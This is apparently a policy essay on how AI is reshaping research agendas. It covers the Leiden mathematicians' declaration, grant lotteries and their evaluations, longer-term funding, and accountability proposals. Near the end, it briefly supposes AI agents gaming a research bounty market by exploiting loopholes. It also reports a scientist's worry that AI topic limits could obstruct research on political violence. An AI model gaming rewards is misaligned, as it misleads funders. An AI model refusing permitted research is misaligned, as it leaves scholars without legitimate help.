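Mathematicians had warned about much of this in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars of mathematics drafted it over the next eight months. The members' relations to AI were "extremely varied", according to the blog Silicon Reckoner, so it wasn't written only by opponents of the technology.

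The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) welcomed it. More than 2,600 people have signed, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

Alper and colleagues list five threats. Four are unreliable proofs, missing attribution, distorted career incentives and announcements by press release. The fifth, and the most relevant to control of the agenda, is that researchers may come to favour questions because automated mathematics can handle them, when experts should be judging which questions matter most. They add that universities short of money may push mathematicians into partnerships with technology companies on unequal terms.

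They also explain why companies are interested in mathematics. Solving famous problems advertises their products, and because computers can check formal proofs without human help, companies can generate vast numbers of problems and train their models on the results. An answer can serve either purpose even if mathematicians don't find it interesting.

Their recommendations address several groups:

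- **Mathematicians** should disclose the AI tools they use, trace and credit the sources of a result, and take full responsibility for its correctness.
- **Mathematical societies and non-profit funders** should insist on peer-reviewed publication, help researchers negotiate with companies and support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry.
- **Governments** should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.
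- **Companies** working with mathematicians should meet the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and let employees speak openly about corporate priorities.

The declaration does not bind companies, and its drafters concede that mathematicians lack the standing in corporate decisions that they have in public policy. The companies' behaviour since then has been mixed. OpenAI took some of AGMAI's advice, and in October it joined Anthropic and the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, in a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt. The money will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, and OpenAI pledged $5 million of it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

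This money is useful, but the declaration asked for institutions that don't depend on industry, and these are becoming harder to find. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives AGMAI technical support and is also one of five partners in Google DeepMind's mathematics programme, which Rives describes in *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*. AGMAI's blunt request to stop testing suggests that such ties haven't silenced its members.

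### Publicity, or the mathematicians' own list

One interpretation of the autumn's events is that AI companies pull mathematics toward whatever brings publicity. The way OpenAI came to work on Navier–Stokes supports this. In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the field.

The October release fits that reading less well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) finds that 90 of the solved problems are on a list of the "top 500" in mathematics, which AI models ranked. The other 282, about three quarters, are not on it, and a company that only wanted headlines would have had little reason to publish them. If journalists and funders start using the list to decide which problems are important, AI models will be helping to set priorities in mathematics as well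 as solving problems.

The second reading is that the companies are working through the mathematicians' own agenda. Hilbert posed the original version of one solved problem in 1900, and others came from Erdős and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium problems. On this view, the companies have changed the order in which the field's questions are answered, but not the questions themselves. Mathematics was also the only field where Tang and Yang found AI ideas at least as varied as human papers.

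Falling prices strengthen this reading. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and one attempt in eleven works, a solved problem costs about $1,100 to $11,000. A mathematics department could afford that for a question no company cares about. Such a question might also be easier than a famous one, because fewer people have tried it.

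This depends on the public getting good models. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that everybody would soon have Astra or something as good. Public models with the Astra name followed within months. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the company's free-access programme for researchers, which began in July and allocated its first 10,000 places by lottery, is expanding to as many as 200,000 people.

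But the programme covers public models, and by the time Astra was public OpenAI had already used a newer internal model on its 4,000 problems. If that pattern continues, companies will get the first attempt at every problem that a new model can solve. Waiting a few months for the public version does little harm to mathematicians working on neglected problems, because nobody is racing them, but one who has spent years on a famous conjecture could lose most of the reward for that work.

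Buckmaster and Alpöge are a partial exception, because they reached their first results before OpenAI had begun training the model that solved Navier–Stokes. They had models that outsiders could use and a good idea of where to look. But few mathematicians have a collaborator who works at an AI company, so the pair's success may be hard to repeat.

The weak point of the second reading is that open problems are only part of a research agenda. Mathematicians also decide which structures to define and which conjectures to make, and these choices produce the problems that will be famous in 50 years. If the field's attention and jobs go to people who solve old problems with AI, fewer people may do the work that creates new ones. The autumn's results don't test this, because they all addressed existing questions.

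### What mathematicians now spend their time on

The evidence that mathematicians are changing their research is still indirect, since only a few months have passed. The clearest evidence is the work that follows a release. Mathematicians will need years to make sense of the October results, and the burden of checking them falls mainly on mathematicians, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. By 8 October OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Lean had verified about 42% of the results, but a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it.

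If an expert needed two weeks to understand each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, reading them all would take one person about 30 years. That would be very little work if it were spread over thousands of mathematicians, but only a few specialists can read any given manuscript. A batch of machine proofs can easily fill a year that those specialists had planned to spend on their own questions. This demand on specialists' time is probably the companies' largest effect on the agenda so far, and the new $15 million will strengthen it by paying people to evaluate AI's output.

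Some mathematicians want to decide for themselves how the field is reorganised. According to Willison (2026), Tao expects what he calls "big mathematics", in which large, decentralised groups do the creative parts and leave most of the technical work to AI. In March, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians protect their intellectual autonomy and build tools for academic needs.

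The most practical proposals come from 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges departments to change how they review and hire, because the relative value of different kinds of work is shifting quickly. The participants want credit for joining large collaborations, building libraries of formal proofs and writing clear exposition. Hiring rules affect what young mathematicians dare to work on, and departments can change them without any company's permission. If a department rewarded a good new question as much as the answer to an old one, its doctoral students would have a reason to work on problems that nobody has listed yet.

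## Grant lotteries and other safeguards

Several funders have changed how they choose proposals so that ideas a ranking would place too low get a chance. Some use a partial lottery, in which they screen proposals for quality and then draw the winners at random from those that pass.

### How four funders use a draw

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 each for health research that might transform a field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Three assessors read each proposal without knowing who wrote it, and vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and workable. Proposals with at least two yes votes enter the pool. A spreadsheet gives each one a random number, and the council funds them in that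 order until the money runs out. Under the council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), assessors still may not score or rank proposals. They should also look for ideas "likely to be untested and lacking supporting data", qualities that an ordinary panel would probably count against a proposal.

From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research charity, used a lottery to award some of the grants in Experiment!, its programme for risky ideas. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff narrowed each round to 80 to 120 proposals, and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every proposal the jury considered fundable into a drum, including the jury's favorites, and drew as many winners as the jury had picked. This let the foundation compare winners chosen by experts with winners chosen by luck.

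The British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, has chosen the winners of its £10,000 grants by lottery since 2022. Its fellows first check each proposal against a quality threshold, and about 60% pass, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

The Swiss National Science Foundation leaves the least to chance. It ranks proposals for its postdoctoral fellowships and draws only among those near the funding line. To decide which proposals are close enough, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, calculate an expected rank for each one:

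expected rank of i = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of the chance that k is at least as good as i.

The chance that one proposal is at least as good as another is estimated from panel members' scores, after an adjustment for members who mark strictly or generously. Suppose a panel can fund two of four proposals, and A is almost certainly the best. If the chances that A, C and D are at least as good as B are 90%, 45% and 10%, B's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of those chances, or 2.45. If the chances that A, B and D are at least as good as C are 90%, 55% and 15%, C's expected rank is 2.6. An ordinary ranking would fund B over C because of this tiny difference.

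Heyard and colleagues instead put a range around each rank, and a proposal enters the draw if its range overlaps the funding line. They use a range with a 50% chance of containing the true rank and call this "a political choice" because it keeps the draw small. A wider range would leave more to chance. When they tried the method on the fellowship round of February 2020, only two of the five panels needed a draw.

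Chance also plays a smaller part in New Zealand than the word "lottery" suggests. Of the 394 proposals the council received between 2013 and 2019, assessors rejected 308. The other 86 entered the draw, and 56 of them won. Assessors therefore eliminated about ten times as many proposals as the draw did.

### Who applies and who wins

Draws seem to attract new applicants. The British Academy received about 600 applications a round before it introduced the draw, and more than 1,100 in the latest round it reports. The mix of people changed too, as it did at Freiraum, a German programme for new ideas in university teaching. Freiraum holds its draw before peer review. Applicants send an outline of 1,500 characters, the foundation draws 500 of the outlines, and only those applicants write full proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach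 and colleagues, 2025) compares 2024 with 2022, when the programme accepted proposals first come, first served. The British Academy figures in the table are interim and come from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*.

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white researchers, British Academy, before the draw | 25% | 19% |
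| Non-white researchers, British Academy, with the draw | 35% | 34% |
| Women, Freiraum, before the draw | 41% | 38% |
| Women, Freiraum, with the draw | 45% | 47% |

These are comparisons over time, so other changes could explain part of the difference, and the rise in Freiraum's female winners is only just statistically significant. The British Academy's later figures also show a smaller improvement for researchers of Asian heritage. They went from 13% of applications and 11% of awards to 19% and 17%, so their share of awards was still two points below their share of applications. A fair draw would produce such a gap only by luck, so it may come from the quality check before the draw.

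At the Volkswagen Foundation, women won one grant in six before the draw and one in four with it, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke attributes this to age, since early-career researchers gained from the draw and more of them are women. The foundation also found that small research fields won a fairer share of grants, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary from a group that campaigns for better research assessment. This finding is the most relevant to the research agenda because the other evaluations mostly counted people rather than the questions they studied.

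A draw may also reduce the discouragement that did such damage in the Dutch grant competition. New Zealand's council tells unsuccessful applicants whether assessors declined their proposal or judged it "fundable but not funded". Applicants who get the second message know that the assessors approved of their idea. A useful study would test whether this makes them more likely to apply again.

### What draws cost and what they produce

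In Liu and colleagues' survey, 75% of New Zealand applicants said the draw made no difference to the time they spent applying, though supporters had hoped draws would save applicants time. The median time spent was ten days. Applicants still had to write a proposal good enough to convince the assessors.

Freiraum saves more time because most losing applicants never write a full proposal. Applicants reported spending about six hours on the outline and 39 on the full version, not counting their collaborators' time. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round used €4.2 million worth of working time across everyone involved, compared with €13.1 million if every applicant who said they would have submitted a full proposal had done so. The estimate relies on applicants' self-reported hours and intentions, but even a much smaller saving would be useful. Of the applicants, 50% preferred this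 procedure and 48% preferred ordinary review.

There is less evidence on results. In the Volkswagen comparison, 60% of projects in both groups led to publications, and the groups produced similar numbers of patents. This is reassuring, but the whole programme made only 183 grants, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Publication is also a weak test for a programme that wanted a few spectacular successes and expected many failures.

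New Zealand's draw was a real experiment because chance alone decided who in the pool won funding. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate, with a plausible range from 0.67 to 1.39. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive, according to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford. The experiment compared having a grant with not having one, so it can't show whether assessors would have chosen better projects than the draw did.

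### The information a draw throws away

Critics at a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference said that scientific quality must decide who gets money and that anything else risks being arbitrary. Some evidence supports them. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) found that, among more than 130,000 NIH grants, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations, even after accounting for the applicants' earlier records. A funder that ignores such scores will back some worse projects.

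Fang and Casadevall (2016) reply in *Research Funding* that panels can weed out poor proposals but can't rank the good ones. With a colleague, they reanalysed the same kind of NIH data and found that scores barely predicted productivity among the top fifth of proposals. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels scored the same proposals and agreed only slightly better than chance. They also cite a calculation that reliably detecting small differences would take at least 100 reviewers per proposal.

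Both sides can be right, because reviewers' scores are more useful when proposals differ more in quality. Suppose a funder has 20 pairs of proposals and can fund one from each pair. If the two are similar in quality, reviewers might pick the better one 55% of the time, or 11 times, compared with an average of 10 for a coin toss. If they differ widely, reviewers might pick the better one 90% of the time, or 18 times, while a coin toss would still average 10. So a funder loses little by using a lottery among proposals of similar quality, but a lot by using one among all proposals.

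That favors the Swiss design for large, ordinary grants. Ten of the New Zealand researchers suggested a similar approach, in which funders pay for the standout proposals and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's simpler draw is easier to defend for small grants meant for untested ideas, since those proposals contain little that can be scored.

### Why the place of the draw matters

A grant lottery protects unusual ideas only if they get into the draw. Suppose a funder has 50 awards and receives 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are long shots. An AI system cuts the list to 200 and, because it learned from past successes, keeps only 2 of the long shots. If the funder picks winners at random from this shortlist, it will fund 0.5 long shots on average (50 × 2/200), with a 56% chance of funding none. If it instead draws from all the proposals that meet a basic quality standard, and 600 do, including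 30 long shots, it will fund 2.5 on average (50 × 30/600), and the chance of funding none falls to about 7%.

Moving the draw to the beginning doesn't help if the same AI still ranks the proposals afterwards:

| Procedure | Long shots funded on average |
|---|---|
| AI shortlists 200, then a draw picks 50 | 0.5 |
| A draw picks 250, then AI keeps the best 50 | 0.5 |
| A quality floor passes 600, then a draw picks 50 | 2.5 |
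| A draw picks 50 from all 1,000 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the draw lets through an average of 12.5 long shots, but the AI then keeps them at the same rate as before, 2 in 50, which leaves 0.5. The draw has to replace the AI's ranking because it can't undo the ranking's effect. The floor in the third row removes 400 weak proposals and still funds as many long shots as a pure lottery, as long as it rejects unusual ideas no more often than others.

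AI could also weaken a lottery by letting applicants write an acceptable proposal in an hour. They could then enter many times, and each extra entry would raise their chance of winning. Outlines of 1,500 characters would be particularly easy to produce in large numbers. A funder could limit applications per person, as the NIH did, or raise the quality floor, which would give the screeners more power again.

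Governments can also filter proposals before any draw. New Zealand will close its Health Research Council and move health funding to a new body, Research Funding New Zealand, according to eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026). The council's Explorer Grants were still running in August, when University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) listed seven new winners. In October the government published five-year plans and said it expects all public science spending to follow the priorities in them, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Government releases Pillar Investment Plans to guide science investment* (2026). The council was still working out what this means for its grants. If officials allow only proposals that match the plans to enter, the government will have narrowed the pool before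 the council draws from it.

### Paying people for longer

Lotteries still choose among projects, but funders can also protect exploratory research by choosing scientists and letting them change projects as they go. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biomedical researchers this way. In the years that economists have studied, it appointed them for five years at a time, reviewed them leniently the first time, and withdrew its support gradually if it did not renew them. Its terms now last seven years. NIH grants usually last three to five years and pay for a project that the scientist has described in advance, and renewal depends heavily on how that project went.

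In *Incentives and Creativity*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared Howard Hughes investigators with scientists who relied on NIH grants. Because Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing well, they limited the comparison group to winners of prestigious early-career prizes and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the investigators'. After their appointment, the investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Their research topics also changed more than the comparison group's.

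They also published 35% more papers that earned fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. That is good evidence that the institute's rules changed what they tried, since scientists who were simply better should have had fewer such papers.

Patience matters when funding risky projects. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. The chance that it has worked is 27% after three years and 65% after ten. A scientist whose next grant depends on a success within three years would sensibly avoid it, while one who expects to pass her first review without a success might take it on.

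The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patience, because Howard Hughes also gives its investigators money, prestige and time free from grant writing. The institute's approach could also strengthen the Matthew effect, since it rewards people who are already successful. But it acts on an earlier point of control than a lottery does. The scientist still does the searching and generates the ideas herself, and she can start on a new idea without first winning a contest. She can also ignore an AI system's shortlist without losing funding.

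### A person who answers for each question

Most safeguards proposed for research that relies on AI haven't been tested in trials like these. The most common proposal is that a named person should take responsibility. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists must oversee the agents they use, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work from colleagues and the public. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that research teams could appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for AI-assisted contributions.

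These proposals are mainly about whether results are sound. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) extends them to the choice of questions, the ranking stage. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an AI that knows people's values perfectly and would choose the same questions people would. They still wouldn't let it decide, because they think the choice gets its authority from people having deliberated about it, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't replace the vote. They welcome AI that proposes research agendas, provided that people set the standards for judging the proposals, can give reasons for adopting a proposal, and keep real power to reject it.

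Heidari and Mohseni concede that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, and that insisting on human understanding could delay a cure. They respond to the concern about delay by arguing that doctors can use a treatment that works while scientists are still finding out why, as they did for a long time with general anesthesia. This argument is convincing for treatments but less so for the choice of research questions, where the delay comes before anyone has found a treatment.

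The support for this safeguard is an argument about legitimacy, not experimental evidence that accountable people choose better questions. The safeguard could also easily become a formality. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) warns that putting a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create "an illusion of accountability". If an agent proposes 60 questions a week and the responsible scientist has two hours to review them, she can give each one two minutes. The paper recommends that responsibility follow control, so a company that knows about a flaw in its model should share the blame with a user who couldn't have seen it.

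Accountability could also increase herding. The drug executives who backed amyloid could defend themselves if it failed by saying that the best-known academics had recommended it. A scientist who has to answer for her choices may prefer the AI's top-ranked idea for the same reason. Asking her to explain why she turned down other ideas, as well as why she chose that one, would weaken this defense a little.

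### Several rankings, and rankings that others can check

A funder could use several independent rankers instead of one. Several independent funders are far more likely than a single ranking to give an unfashionable idea a chance, and the same reasoning applies to rankers. But the evidence suggests that AI rankers may not be independent enough. Mixing language models closed only about 40% of the gap in variety between AI ideas and human papers, and the three models at the "la Caixa" Foundation agreed far more often than independent judges would.

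How a funder combines the rankings also matters. Suppose three rankers place an idea 3rd, 400th and 600th out of 1,000, and the funder has 50 awards. If the funder averages the ranks, the idea's average is 334 and it has no chance. If each ranker controls about a third of the awards, the first ranker funds it. The second method would also fund some of each ranker's worst mistakes, which is worthwhile if the rankers disagree for good reasons and wasteful if they don't.

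Funders and companies could also publish their ranking objectives and let outsiders audit them. Publication helps most when the objective is readable, like the question officials asked ChatGPT about humanities grants. If the ranking comes from a trained model, auditors would have to test the model, for example by checking how its rankings change when it predicts a different outcome. Applicants could have AI write proposals to suit a published objective, and the ranking would then favor those who do this best.

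Small audits can also miss a system's mistakes. Suppose a system rejects 400 proposals, of which 20 are excellent. If auditors send 40 of the rejected proposals to full review, they will find two excellent ones on average, but there is a 12% chance that they will find none and conclude that the system is working. A funder that chooses some winners by lottery gets a better audit, because years later it can compare those projects with the ones the AI ranked highly, much as the Volkswagen Foundation compared projects chosen by lottery with those chosen by its jury.

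### Markets where AI agents trade ideas

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a larger change in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They expect ideas to become almost free while tests stay expensive. They want markets in which AI agents and human researchers negotiate over scarce resources such as laboratory access. These markets would price contributions and credit the people and agents who made them. One aim is to keep research projects diverse and avoid duplicated work.

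A market could encourage diversity by splitting a fixed bounty for each question among everyone who works on it. If funders offered 100 for question A and 60 for question B, ten agents would settle with six on A and four on B, much as the ambitious chemists in Kitcher's model spread out in pursuit of a prize.

A bounty market would rank research questions and pay for work on them through one mechanism. The case for it comes from models like Kitcher's, since no such market yet exists for science. The simulated community with one AI adviser gives some support to varying what agents are told, but only when the advice fits the team. Whoever posts the bounties would set the agenda, and a question that nobody wants to pay for would have no bounty. Tomašev and colleagues accept that markets tend to neglect research that benefits everyone, and that some agents could collude against the others. They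 also note that agents are good at finding loopholes in simulated tests. An agent could probably find one here too, by describing a popular question in unusual words to collect the reward for a rare one.

### Money and computers outside the ranking

A simpler proposal acts on the paying stage by reserving part of the budget for work that no AI has ranked. In the earlier example, a funder that draws all 50 winners from the AI's shortlist funds an average of 0.5 long shots. If it reserves 10 awards for a draw from the 600 proposals above the quality floor, the average rises to 0.9. If it reserves only one award, the average rises only to 0.54. New Zealand's Explorer Grants, probably the nearest existing model, accounted for about 2% of the council's spending, the same share as one award in 50.

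A reserve of that size does more for the few scientists who win it than for the field, and a government looking for savings can cut it easily. Scientists might also treat the money as second-rate. A Volkswagen winner from the University of Bayreuth told the 2022 conference that nobody at his university did. Dagmar Simon, who evaluated the programme, thinks the foundation's high reputation explains this and that a less well-known funder might have met a different reaction.

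Public computing is a safeguard at the searching and generating stages. Scientists who can run capable models themselves don't have to accept a company's shortlist or share their plans with it. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), based on discussions among 47 participants from seven countries, stresses that access to computing affects who can take part in research that uses AI, and that universities have to divide limited AI resources among researchers and fields. A committee that divides them is ranking research again, so a university could move control from a company to its own computing office. A lottery could help here too, and OpenAI has already used one to allocate free places for researchers.

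Wider access also doesn't guarantee more varied research. In one of the simulations, the community did best under heavy use when only half the teams had the AI. A public system that offers everyone the same model with the same default settings will make access fairer, but it will still give teams the same suggestions.

### Which choices scientists want to keep

The scientists Ai2 interviewed were happy to let AI agents handle large datasets, code, records of procedures and administration. They wanted a say in which tasks agents take on, how they do them and how the results are judged. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out and who vouches for a finding. Ai2 proposes working with scientists to build tests of these things, such as one for whether an agent overlooks studies that contradict its conclusion, but it hasn't built them yet.

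The scientists disagreed on where to draw the line. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist refuses to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist could see it writing routine descriptions of methods and results. Several liked AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used AI on other people's unpublished work. A funder does something similar when it lets AI sort proposals. A political scientist feared that limits on what an AI will discuss could obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses.

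Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and 17 people from its own network can't represent scientists in general. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), another small study, had similar findings. Its participants described AI output as generic and shallow even when it was accurate, so they used it only for low-stakes tasks. But when Liao and colleagues looked at how scientists use ChatGPT, they found that those exploring a new direction often ask it what to investigate. The samples differ, but researchers may also be less willing to let AI choose their questions when they talk to an interviewer than when they are working.

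An early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Choosing a research question is also a skill, and scientists learn it partly by choosing badly. A student who has only picked from an AI's shortlist may later sit on a grant panel, or sign as the person responsible for an agent's work, without much basis for saying the list is wrong.
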